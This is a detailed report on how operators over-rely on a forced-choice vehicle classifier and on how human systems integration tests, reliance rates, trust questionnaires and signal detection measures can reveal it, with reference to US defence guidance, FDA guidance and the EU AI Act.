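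Later work offers qualified support for forcing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that forcing and deliberation had positive effects, though other results were mixed, but it notes that studies often don't relate people's reliance to their expertise or the task's difficulty. Gaole He (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, divided fact-checking into smaller steps in an experiment with 233 people. This worked better than a single decision in some situations, such as when the advice was misleading, and it was effective for people who carefully considered the intermediate steps.

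### Short deadlines and crowded screens

An operator who has ten seconds to decide can't wait 30. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites research suggesting that, under time pressure, AI suggestions can make decisions faster but less accurate. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Rastogi and colleagues, who found that people were less likely to anchor on a model's answer when they had more time to think, and so gave people longer when the model's confidence was low. An operator can't slow down a convoy to get more time, but the system can raise an alert earlier.

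The forcing trials described here gave people one case at a time. Their results may not carry over to a busy video feed, where operators also have other tasks to attend to, as participants did in the 1993 engine-monitoring experiment.

Suppose that 12 vehicles appear each minute and a careful look takes 15 seconds, so the operator can check only four of them. Sorting by score, lowest first, would put a truck at 0.60 ahead of a personnel carrier at 0.95. With the earlier costs of 100 for a wrong "personnel carrier" and 5 for a wrong "truck", the expected cost of accepting the label is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for the carrier and 0.40 × 5 = 2 for the truck, so sorting by expected cost puts the carrier first. It would also move up a bus wrongly labelled "personnel carrier, 95%", which sorting by score would leave near the bottom.

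### The operator's own doubt

An operator's own confidence affects how much they rely on a classifier. In *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2025), 112 online participants judged whether people earned more than $100,000, first alone and then with a model's help. They rated their reliance on the model 13% lower when they were sure of themselves. The model's confidence changed these ratings by less than 5%.

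This would be sensible if people knew when they were right. Ma and colleagues found in a small side study that people's stated confidence had no statistical relation to their accuracy. They therefore estimated each person's chance of being right from earlier answers. Participants judged 20 cases of whether someone earned more than $50,000, a program inferred the rules they seemed to be using, and participants corrected those rules. For each new case, the program found the ten most similar past cases with known answers, applied the person's rules to them, and calculated:

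chance of being right = average over the ten cases of [w × c + (1 − w) × 0.5], where w = 2 / (2 + d)

Here c is 1 if the rules give the right answer for the past case and 0 otherwise, and d measures how different that case is from the new one. A very different case counts as a 50% chance of being right. If all ten cases have a d of 2, then w is 0.5, and a person whose rules get eight of them right has an estimated chance of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%.

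The estimates were moderately correlated with people's actual accuracy (r = 0.48). Ma and colleagues then ran a trial with 293 people and a model that was right 70% of the time:

| Help given | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1% |
| Model's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| Same, with the person's estimated chance of being right | 75.8% |
| The person answers first if their estimated chance is higher, otherwise the model does | 76.7% |
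| Model's answer hidden if the person's estimated chance is higher, with an explanation always shown | 75.4% |

Changing the order of work was the only method that gave significantly better accuracy than showing the model's confidence, though the other two came close to significance. About a quarter of the people who saw their own estimate doubted it, and some lost confidence when the estimate was low.

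The method suits cases that a few facts can describe, and such rules would be hard to write for recognising a blurred vehicle. It could also underestimate operators on unlisted objects. A bus, for example, resembles none of the past cases, so the estimate of the operator's ability falls towards 50%, even though most people recognise a bus at once. For a video feed, it seems more practical to measure each operator's accuracy on practice images, separately for day, night and dust, and to ask for the operator's answer first in conditions where they outperform the classifier.

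### Whether an explanation can replace a score

Explanations of a label usually show which parts of the input influenced it. If a classifier labelled a harvester "personnel carrier", a map of those parts might highlight the large wheels and metal body. The map would help explain why the classifier chose this label over the other three, but it would not show that none of the four labels fits, and it could make the wrong label more convincing.

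*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, tested explanations together with confidence. According to Papantonis and Belle, people who saw a model's prediction and confidence did better than either people or the model alone, when people and model had similar accuracy. Adding explanations brought no further improvement. In the income study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, explanations also did not help people tell confident predictions from unconfident ones.

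Papantonis and Belle gave one group only the model's predictions and another the predictions with confidence scores. A third group also saw how often the model correctly identified people in each income band, and a fourth saw all of this plus explanations. The model was right 75% of the time, and every group except the predictions-only group did significantly better. The group with explanations did not improve significantly on its unaided answers, though it had less room to improve than the first two groups. Most of the gains came when the person was unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, accuracy fell slightly, but significantly only in the group with explanations.

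Explanations did help people identify which facts influenced the model, predict its answers, and work out which changes would alter an answer. This understanding is useful in training, where an operator has time to study why the classifier confuses two vehicles. During a decision, a calibrated score and a separate warning about unfamiliar objects are more direct signs of uncertainty. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that different tasks may need different kinds of support, so explanations may still be worth testing for a particular job.

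### Two recommended sequences

The tables mark a step as tested if an experiment has tried it with people, usually in a different task. None of the experiments described here tried either sequence as a whole. For decisions that operators must make in seconds:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Before duty, operators read the card and take lessons that include unlisted objects and confident errors | Lessons tested: they helped in one of two tasks. Unlisted objects inferred |
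| The screen shows the label and its calibrated score beside the object | Tested, with mixed results |
| The system puts the labels with the highest expected cost first | Inferred from the cost rule |
| The operator decides whether the object is any of the listed types before considering which one | Inferred |
| Before an action that nobody can undo, the operator gets confirmation from another source or holds back | Inferred from the Patriot and face-search cases |

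When there is more time, operators need the same preparation but can work in a different order:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The operator studies the image and records a label or "none of these" before seeing the classifier's answer | Tested: people followed less wrong advice, with no clear gain in overall accuracy |
| The screen then shows the classifier's label, its score and any warning of an unfamiliar object | Score tested, with mixed results. Warning inferred |
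| If the two answers differ, the operator gets another view or passes the case to a second reader | Second reader tested only by calculation, from doctors' separate assessments. Another view inferred |
| If they agree, the operator still gets independent evidence before an action that nobody can undo | Inferred |
| The operator can open an explanation after recording an answer | Inferred |

The operator and the classifier may make the same mistake, as people and the model often did in the Serengeti experiment, so their agreement can feel like confirmation even when both are wrong. If dust hides a truck's cargo bed in the picture, neither can see it. A second camera or a radio report is a better check than a second opinion on the same picture.

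## What a human systems integration test should measure

A developer can measure a classifier's accuracy without involving an operator, by comparing its labels for a set of images with the true labels. Suppose two teams use the same vehicle classifier, which gets 92% of the test images right. One team knows that it labels everything, and the other believes that it reports "unknown" when in doubt. The measured accuracy is 92% for both teams because the test doesn't depend on what operators believe.

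A human systems integration (HSI) test puts the operator, the display and the classifier together, and measures what the operator understands and does. Adding buses and harvesters to the classifier's test images would show how often they get a military label, and with what scores, but not whether an operator would accept "personnel carrier" for a bus. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has focused on the technical product's performance and reliability, and not on how it works once operators are using it.

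### The 2024 guide and its 13 concepts

The US Defense Department's 2024 guide to HSI testing, which contains the school-bus case, names 13 concepts to examine. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) repeats them and recommends an action for each. It groups them by the stages of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making that many military officers know:

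| Stage | Concept | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models | Whether operators can predict what the system will do |
| | Awareness of limits | Whether they know where it fails |
| | Situational awareness | Whether they know what is going on around them, using more than their own reports |
| | Information: accuracy and uncertainty | Whether these meet operators' needs in each condition |
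| | Information: usefulness | Whether it helps them complete their tasks |
| | Information: clarity | Whether they understand it when they are busy |
| | Explanations | Whether these affect decisions and results |
| Decide | Trust and reliance | Whether trust matches performance in each condition |
| | Emergence | What unplanned behaviour appears in unscripted exercises |
| | Workload | How hard operators work in normal and abnormal conditions |
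| Act | Division of tasks | Which tasks people do and which the system does |
| | Usability | Whether the system is useful and easy to use |
| | Training quality | Whether the training works for typical operators |

The 2024 guide is advisory and does not require programs to run these tests. It also warns that an interface cannot make an unpredictable system understandable. If a classifier calls the same bus a truck in one frame and a tank in the next, no wording on the screen will help an operator predict the next label. Operators can still learn that the classifier will always give one of four labels. The 2025 guidebook says the developer must redesign the system if people cannot work with the model in the way the task requires, even if the model performs as intended.

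For a forced-choice classifier, the most important things to measure are operators' mental models, their awareness of the classifier's limits, the accuracy and uncertainty of information, and trust and reliance. Each measure should be one that could reveal an operator's false belief.

### What operators expect the screen to show

The simplest way to test an operator's mental model of the classifier is to ask for a prediction. The operator looks at a picture of a bus, without seeing the classifier's output, and says what the screen will show. The correct answer is one of the classifier's four vehicle labels. An operator who expects "unknown" or a blank screen wrongly believes that the classifier can decline to answer.

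The wording of the question affects the result. If the options are the four labels, "unknown" and a blank screen, someone guessing at random will pick a vehicle label two times out of three. It is better to ask "Will the screen show a label?" and to include some pictures of an empty road, where a system that labels only the objects it detects will show nothing. Asking directly whether the classifier can answer "unknown" reveals what is being tested, so that question should come last. Testers can also ask how high the score might be, since an operator may know that a bus gets a label but expect the score to be low.

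Testers should look at each person's results. Suppose 20 operators each make ten predictions about unlisted objects, and 14 of them get all ten right while the other six each get only three right. The average of 79% could be mistaken for fair knowledge across the group, when six operators usually expect the classifier to decline.

A drawing of the planned screen is enough for this test, so the developer can run it before the classifier works, while the design is still easy to change. The guidebook recommends showing AI systems to their future users early and often. It also notes that testers can often assess a plan for dividing work between people and a system before anyone has chosen a model.

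### Where operators expect the classifier to fail

Operators may know that the classifier always gives a label without knowing that it does badly at night. Testers can measure this awareness of its limits, which the guide calls "boundary awareness", by asking operators how many of 100 listed vehicles the classifier will label correctly by day, at night and in dust, then comparing the answers with test results. On the sample card for operators in the previous section, the classifier was right 92% of the time by day and 74% at night. An operator who answers 90 for both is off by 2 points by day and 16 at night. The night error is the dangerous one because the estimate is too high.

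Operators should also estimate their own accuracy in each condition, since they need both figures to judge when to overrule the classifier.

A more practical version shows operators new pictures and asks which labels they would accept without checking. If the pictures were ones they had seen in training, they may remember which ones the classifier got wrong. The result is good if the classifier is nearly always right on the pictures they accept and none of those pictures shows an object missing from the classifier's list of labels.

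### Whether the information is good enough

Calibration tests show whether a score is accurate in each condition. Under the guidebook, an HSI test also checks whether that accuracy meets the operators' needs. Suppose a rule lets operators act on a label only if it is at least 99% likely to be right. A score that can be off by five percentage points is too inaccurate for this rule, but may be good enough for deciding which vehicle to look at first.

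The operator also has to read the score correctly. Testers can show "truck, 80%" and ask how many of 100 such labels would be wrong. The answer is 20, provided that every object is one of the four listed vehicles. They can then ask the same question about a road that also carries buses. An operator who still answers 20 understands the percentage but has missed that the classifier must label every bus as one of the four vehicles. The guidebook recommends measuring clarity during realistic surges in workload, so testers should repeat these questions when vehicles arrive quickly.

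### Reliance as two rates

Tests of reliance count what people do with the labels. The usual definitions give two rates:

over-reliance = wrong labels accepted ÷ all wrong labels shown

under-reliance = right labels rejected ÷ all right labels shown

Take an invented operator who sees 200 labels, of which 150 are right and 50 wrong:

| | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 138 | 20 |
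| Rejected | 12 | 30 |

The operator accepted 20 of the 50 wrong labels, an over-reliance rate of 40%, and rejected 12 of the 150 right ones, an under-reliance rate of 8%. The operator therefore agreed with the classifier on 158 of the 200 labels, or 79%. Another operator who accepted all 50 wrong labels and 108 of the right ones would have the same agreement rate, so agreement alone is a poor measure.

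A test should report how often operators accept correct advice separately from how often they override wrong advice, because a gain in one can hide a lack of progress in the other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone approving a display based on the overall rate could think that it helps operators catch errors.

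With a forced-choice classifier, testers should also calculate over-reliance separately for unlisted objects. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong labels were on listed vehicles, and the operator accepted six of them, while the other 20 were on buses and harvesters, and the operator accepted 14. Over-reliance is then 20% for listed vehicles and 70% for unlisted objects, and the combined rate of 40% is far from both. Testers can't calculate under-reliance for unlisted objects, because the classifier never labels them correctly.

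Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a finer measure. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of 22 experiments, they object that the usual rates cannot distinguish people who judge the advice well from people who happen to give the same answer as the system. Their two rates cover only cases where the advice could change a result for better or worse, and require the person to answer before seeing it:

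relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose the same operator had answered before seeing the label. On the 150 images with right labels, 30 first answers were wrong, and the operator corrected 18 of them after seeing the label, so relative AI reliance is 60%. On the 50 images with wrong labels, 40 first answers were right. The operator kept 26 of them and gave up 14 because of the classifier, so relative self-reliance is 65%. The operator also accepted six other wrong labels, but these matched mistakes they had already made, so the display didn't cause those errors. On the last four images, the operator kept a first answer that was wrong but differed from the label. Testers should record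 the final answer as well, because an operator can reject a wrong label and still be wrong.

These rates show the display's effect more clearly, but asking for a first answer can itself reduce over-reliance, as the experiments on cognitive forcing found. Operators who will see labels immediately on duty should see them immediately in the test. Testers can then use the first pair of rates, and have a comparable group judge the same images without labels to see which mistakes people make anyway. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 asked for an answer first, so much of the published evidence may understate over-reliance on displays that show the label immediately.

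Neither pair of rates covers objects that the operator never looks at. Ibrahim and colleagues count delegating to a system when that is undesirable as a form of over-reliance. An operator who stops watching the video and looks only at labelled objects has delegated the search, and will miss any vehicle that the system doesn't detect. To measure this, the test needs to include some objects that appear on the screen without a label, and count how many the operator reports.

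### What trust questionnaires add

Someone may rely on a system because they trust it or because they have no choice, and their actions look the same in both cases. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, explain that defence researchers could previously study trust only by watching people rely on a system. Their employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, developed a questionnaire called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), in which people rate how far they agree with nine statements. Four concern understanding, such as knowing the system's limitations, and five concern performance, such as whether it works consistently. In tests with military-affiliated and civilian groups, the results supported this division into two parts, and the scores predicted answers on related scales.

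TOAST takes only a minute or two, and testers can repeat it under different conditions. If scores stay at 6 out of 7 after a night session in which the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, operators' trust has not dropped along with performance. Even a high score can't show overtrust on its own, because testers have to compare it with how well the system works.

The questionnaire's questions about understanding are its weak point for a forced-choice classifier, because they measure whether people think they understand the system. An operator who wrongly believes that the classifier reports "unknown" when in doubt will agree that they know its limitations, and may score higher than a colleague who knows they don't understand it. The questionnaire is more useful alongside the prediction test, because together they can identify operators who are confident in a mistaken belief, such as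 expecting a blank screen for a bus. These operators are unlikely to ask for help.

A general question about "the system" can also miss overtrust limited to one kind of object, such as buses. Testers can add a question for each condition, such as "I would act on its label for a vehicle seen at night", though the published validation doesn't cover added questions.

Trust ratings are also a limited guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variance in how often people followed the advice. Questionnaires other than TOAST have limits too. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 validation study, notes that no one had yet comprehensively checked the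 statistical properties of the widely used Trust in Automation Scale, and does so for the scale and a shorter version.

### Three kinds of evidence about one event

The 2024 guide recommends combining behaviour, questionnaires and interviews, and linking all three to the same person and event. Suppose two operators each accept "personnel carrier, 95%" for a bus within three seconds, without zooming in, and both later rate their trust in the system 6 out of 7. When interviewed, the first says that the classifier would have reported "unknown" if it had been unsure. The second reports noticing a row of windows but having four other vehicles to deal with. The first operator needs better training, and the second needs fewer vehicles or more time. Testers who kept only group averages for acceptance and trust could not tell which remedy to choose.

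| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: choices, times, where the operator looked | What the operator did, including things they would not admit or remember | The reason |
| Questionnaires | How trust or workload differs between people and conditions | Beliefs that are wrong but firmly held |
| Interviews | The operator's reasons, including ones the testers never thought of | Anything the operator has forgotten or reinterpreted |

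Testers should interview operators about a decision before revealing the correct answer, because people who learn that the object was a bus may reconstruct their reasoning to fit. An open question such as "What did you take the label to mean?" reveals less than "Did you realise that it might be a bus?" Stopping after every decision would reduce the workload that the test is meant to create, so testers can instead mark a few events during the session and replay the video to the operator straight afterwards.

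A test should also measure why operators made correct decisions. An operator may reject a wrong label on a bus because they recognise the bus, or because they distrust everything the classifier shows that day. An operator who distrusts everything would also reject the right label on the next truck. For this reason, the Department of Defense guidebook warns that test outcomes alone are insufficient. Tests can cover only a small share of the situations operators will meet, so testers also need to know whether people made their decisions for valid reasons.

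### Who takes part and how busy they are

The guidebook recommends assessing training with representative operators rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews picked for their skill. Engineers who built the classifier already know that it has no "unknown" label, so testing them can't show whether the briefing explains this. A picked crew may recognise a bus in a blurred image where an average crew would rely on the label. Participants should meet the same experience and eyesight requirements as the people who will use the system, and should receive the same training, from the same instructors if possible.

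Published research doesn't remove the need for a human systems integration test. Of the 22 reliance experiments in the 2026 review, 20 used novices, and about half came with a caveat about the limits of testing laypeople on tasks unrelated to their expertise. Those experiments can suggest which display to try, but they are weak evidence of how an experienced video analyst will respond to it.

The test workload should be equally realistic. The guidebook calls for measuring workload in normal conditions and, as far as safety allows, in abnormal ones. An operator who sees two vehicles a minute may check every label and get a perfect result. With 12 a minute, a radio to answer and a report to write, the same person may accept every label without checking. A test should include both workloads, because a display that works only at the slower rate may still be acceptable if the organisation can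 limit the load.

Testing operators in one quiet session before delivery is not enough. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing has to involve users throughout a system's life, and that traditional human factors methods need adapting for systems that require continued monitoring after delivery.

### US guidance from 2023 to 2026

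The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, lists the need to emphasise human systems integration among the shortcomings in testing AI. Its chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* treats trust and "justified confidence" as important for getting users to accept these systems. Acceptance is a risky goal for a classifier that always gives an answer, because an operator who wrongly believes it can decline to answer will readily accept it.

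The February 2025 guidebook is more practical because it turns the 13 concepts into actions for a test plan. It also notes that measures of how well a person and a machine work together are still developing, that several of the concepts need new questionnaires, and that explanations and emergence have no ready-made measures.

The guidebook also covers what it calls runtime assurance, an arrangement much like a classifier that withholds its label. A monitor either passes on a model's output or switches to a more dependable alternative, which may be a person. Testers have to check six things, most of which a test of the classifier alone would miss. They check that the monitor detects when the model is undependable, that the switch happens in time and works reliably, and that the alternative does the job well enough. They also check that the parts do not produce harmful new behaviour together,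 that fatigue, inattention, slow responses or bias do not hamper a person taking over, and that the whole arrangement works with the power and cooling available.

The guidebook is described in its own text as the testing community's current consensus and is expected to need updates. In July 2026, CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page still offered the 2024 HSI guide as a resource. The same page has six self-assessment questions for organisations, on topics such as performance metrics, integration and monitoring. None covers what operators believe about the system, so a program could answer all six well and still miss the error in the school-bus case.

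### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, recommends that manufacturers identify critical tasks, where a mistake could seriously harm someone, and test the finished device on those tasks with representative users in realistic conditions. The manufacturer's employees should not normally take part. Testing should follow training by an hour to a day or more, because people forget. A test held straight after the briefing would make operators' knowledge of a classifier look better than it will be on duty.

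The guidance combines observation, knowledge questions and interviews about mistakes, much as the 2024 military guide does. It uses knowledge questions where simulated use can't show whether people have understood something, so they are a good way to test what operators believe a classifier does with objects outside its list of labels. But a manufacturer could apply the guidance too narrowly and count only slips with the controls. Such a test would record no error when a doctor correctly reads a wrong label and acts on it, because the doctor has operated the device as intended. The manufacturer can avoid this by making "recognise a case that fits none of the labels" one of the critical tasks.

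### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically, which the Act calls automation bias.

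These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those uses include many in policing and border control. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written when the change was still a proposal, lists Article 14 among the duties affected. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a starting date of August 2028. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the vehicle classifier on a battlefield.

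Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires less than an HSI test would measure. A provider might try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a warning in the manual, although Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review that instructions do not prevent the bias. The Act doesn't set a maximum rate of over-reliance or require operators to predict what the system will do with an unlisted input. Test results on both would still be useful evidence that people can understand the system's limits, and a provider without them would have little evidence apart from the manual.

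For remote biometric identification, which includes many police face searches, Article 14 bars anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. Two reviewers who see the same lookalike can easily make the same mistake. An HSI test could give pairs of reviewers candidate lists that don't contain the right person and count how often both confirm the same face.

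## Running the operator trial and judging the result

To find out whether a new display helps, an organisation has to compare operators who use it with similar operators who don't. Testing only the new display would show how often operators make mistakes with it, but not how often they would have made them with the label alone or with no classifier. In the invented trial below, the new display adds a calibrated score, a warning for unfamiliar objects and a "none of these" button to the vehicle classifier's label.

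### The procedure

1. Write down the measures and the pass mark before anyone sees a result. With a dozen measures to choose from, someone who wants the display approved can usually find one that improved.
2. Assign operators at random to three groups. One works without the classifier, one sees the bare label, and one sees the new display. Separate groups are safer than having everyone try all three, because an operator who has seen the warning for unfamiliar objects will go on looking for them after it disappears.
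3. Give every group the briefing and practice that operators will get on duty. If only the new-display group learns that the classifier has no "unknown" label, the trial can't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the briefing.
4. Choose images that played no part in training or calibrating the classifier. Include unlisted objects of several kinds, and listed vehicles that the classifier gets wrong with a high score. Keep the scores it really gives, since picking buses with low scores would flatter the display.
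5. Vary the workload. Each operator could judge half of the images at two vehicles a minute and half at twelve, and half of each group could start with the faster session.
6. Shuffle the images, and don't reveal any correct answers until the end.
7. Record each final answer and how long it took, then run the analysis planned in step 1.

In US defence programs, a trial like this could form part of operational testing, in which typical users try a system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the policy and procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems.

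A developer who chooses between versions of a classifier by testing each one alone can reject the version that works best with an operator. In the ovarian tumour study by Konuk and colleagues, temperature scaling looked like a poor choice on five standard measures of the model and its scores, but on patients from familiar hospitals it did best once the researchers combined the model's answers with the doctors'.

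An organisation with enough staff could add a fourth group, in which operators answer without seeing the label and a second operator settles any disagreement with the classifier. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculated how this would have worked in ten existing datasets, with about 41,000 human judgements on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. This method beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

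But when the AI was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than showing the advice, because people working alone often made the same mistake as the AI. A forced-choice classifier is wrong about every unlisted object, so the planted objects need a separate result. Otherwise, a good overall score could hide a serious weakness.

### An invented trial

Suppose that each group has 24 operators and that each operator sees 100 images. Twenty show unfamiliar objects, such as buses and harvesters. The other 80 show listed vehicles, of which the classifier labels 72 correctly and 8 wrongly with high scores. The two groups that see labels produce these results:

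| | Bare label | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels accepted on unfamiliar objects | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong labels accepted on listed vehicles | 25% | 25% |
| Right labels rejected | 5% | 12% |

Each group gave 24 × 20 = 480 answers about unfamiliar objects, but they are worth less than 480 answers from 480 people. An operator who distrusts the classifier will reject most of its labels, so once we know a few of that person's answers, the rest add little. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the count:

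effective answers = all answers ÷ [1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation]

With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, the 480 count as 480 ÷ 2.9, or about 166. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is then

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 166 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 166) ≈ 0.10

so the 30-point improvement has a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 40 points. Counting all 480 answers as independent would give 24 to 36, which is too narrow. With a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen to about 15 to 45. A real trial has to estimate the correlation from its own data, usually with a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between people.

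Recruiting more operators is better than showing each one more images. By the same formula, doubling the number of operators doubles the effective number of answers. Doubling the images per operator adds much less. At a correlation of 0.1, an operator's 20 answers count as about 7 independent ones, 40 would count as about 8, and no number of images would make one operator count as more than 10.

For correct labels, each group's 1,728 answers count as about 213 independent answers, so the 7-point rise in rejections has an interval of about 2 to 12 points.

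These intervals describe what other operators would do with the same images. They don't account for the choice of images, and 20 images can't represent everything that might appear on a road. If all 20 showed buses, the trial would reveal nothing about harvesters, however many operators took part. A mixed-effects model can treat the images as a sample too, but it needs enough different ones.

Suppose operators without the classifier gave 25% of the unfamiliar objects the name of a listed vehicle. The difference between that and the 30% with the new display is too small for this trial to detect. The new display would then have removed most of the harm done by the bare label, but there would be no evidence that it makes operators better at recognising a bus than they are unaided.

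### From the trial to the road

The trial contains far more unfamiliar objects than most roads do, because a realistic share would produce too few answers about them. Its totals therefore have to be reweighted. Before reweighting, the new display prevented 6 wrong acceptances per operator on unfamiliar objects (30% of 20) and caused about 5 more rejections of correct labels (7% of 72). That looks like a net benefit if both errors are equally bad.

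Now take 1,000 images from a road where 20 objects are unfamiliar. Of the 980 listed vehicles, the classifier labels 882 correctly and 98 wrongly. If the trial's rates hold there:

fewer wrong labels accepted = 20 × 0.30 = 6

more right labels rejected = 882 × 0.07 ≈ 62

On that road, the display causes about ten needless rejections for each wrong acceptance it prevents. If 100 of every 1,000 objects were unfamiliar, and the classifier was still right on 90% of the rest, the display would prevent 30 wrong acceptances and cause 57 needless rejections, or about two for each wrong acceptance prevented. The trial's result therefore means little until someone counts the unfamiliar objects in a sample of images from the place of use.

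The trial found no difference in how often operators accepted wrong labels on listed vehicles, but each operator saw only 8 such images, so the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. On the 98 wrong labels of this kind, that is about 11 wrong acceptances, more than the 6 the display prevents on unfamiliar objects. The trial therefore can't rule out that the display does more good or harm on mislabelled trucks than on buses.

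### How the costs decide acceptance

The decision now depends on how bad each error is, as did the choice of threshold below which a classifier withholds its guess. On this road, the new display is worth having if accepting a wrong label is more than about ten times as bad as rejecting a right one (62 ÷ 6).

To be cautious, the organisation could require the display to pass at the unfavourable ends of both intervals, where it prevents only 4 wrong acceptances and adds 108 rejections. With the cost of a rejection set at 1, the results per 1,000 images are:

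| Cost of accepting a wrong label | Net saving, trial averages | Net saving, unfavourable ends |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −32 | −88 |
| 20 | 58 | −28 |
| 100 | 538 | 292 |

At a cost of 5, which might suit a traffic survey, the bare label is better on the trial's averages. At 100 the new display wins even on the cautious calculation. At 20 it probably helps, but the trial is too small to be sure, and the sensible response is to test more operators. (Both estimates are unlikely to be at their unfavourable ends at once, so this is a stricter test than a 95% interval for the net saving.)

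How heavily to penalise a rejection depends on what the operator does next. If they spend 30 seconds getting another view, the extra 62 rejections take about half an hour per 1,000 images. If they dismiss a correctly labelled enemy vehicle and it reaches its target, the rejection could be as harmful as a wrong acceptance. The people who will answer for the consequences should set these penalties before the trial, because it is easy to justify a penalty of 20 or 100 once you know which one lets the display pass.

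When a mistake could kill someone, the new display must do more than beat the old one. With the new display, operators still accept wrong labels on 6 of the 20 unfamiliar objects. The pass mark can include an absolute limit, such as accepting a military label for no more than one bus in 100. But supporting that limit with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent answers about buses, with no military label accepted in any of them. If answers from the same operator have a correlation of 0.1, 24 operators can never provide the equivalent of more than 240 independent answers, however many buses each one sees. A trial of this size therefore can't show that the display is safe enough for firing a weapon.

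### Sensitivity and bias

If operators accept fewer wrong labels, they may have become better at telling wrong labels from right ones, or more willing to reject any label. Signal detection theory measures these two changes separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to catch an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs.

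Let H be the share of right labels that operators accept, and F the share of wrong labels that they accept. Z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means that operators accept wrong labels as readily as right ones, and a higher figure means that they distinguish them better. A negative c means that they lean towards accepting labels, and a positive c that they lean towards rejecting them. For right labels and unfamiliar objects in the invented trial:

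| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| New display | 88% | 30% | 1.70 | −0.33 |

Most of the change is in bias. Operators with the new display are much less inclined to accept a label, and perhaps somewhat better at spotting wrong ones. If their sensitivity had stayed at 1.39, cutting wrong acceptances to 30% would have meant rejecting 19% of right labels instead of 12%. But the rise in sensitivity (d′) could be due to chance, since its 95% interval is about −0.15 to 0.76. The shift in bias (c) is clear, with an interval of 0.40 to 0.85. If greater caution is the only gain, a better briefing might achieve it for less money than a new display.

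Operators should lean towards accepting when nearly nine labels in ten are right and the two errors are equally harmful, and they should become more cautious as wrong acceptances become more harmful. The goal is therefore not necessarily a c of 0.

A change in bias may not show up in overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, others received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, with or without further help, and one group could explore the evidence without a recommendation.

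Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that received recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone, while the c of the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from that of people working alone. Knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but had no effect on bias. The participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so the result is only weak evidence that experienced analysts would shift in the same way, but it is a good reason to report c for experts as well as novices.

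Berger and colleagues measured how well people told good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with people's own answers, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and about 20% of those where it was wrong, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.4. People in those studies tended to keep their own answers, so telling them to be more sceptical would have led them to reject more good advice.

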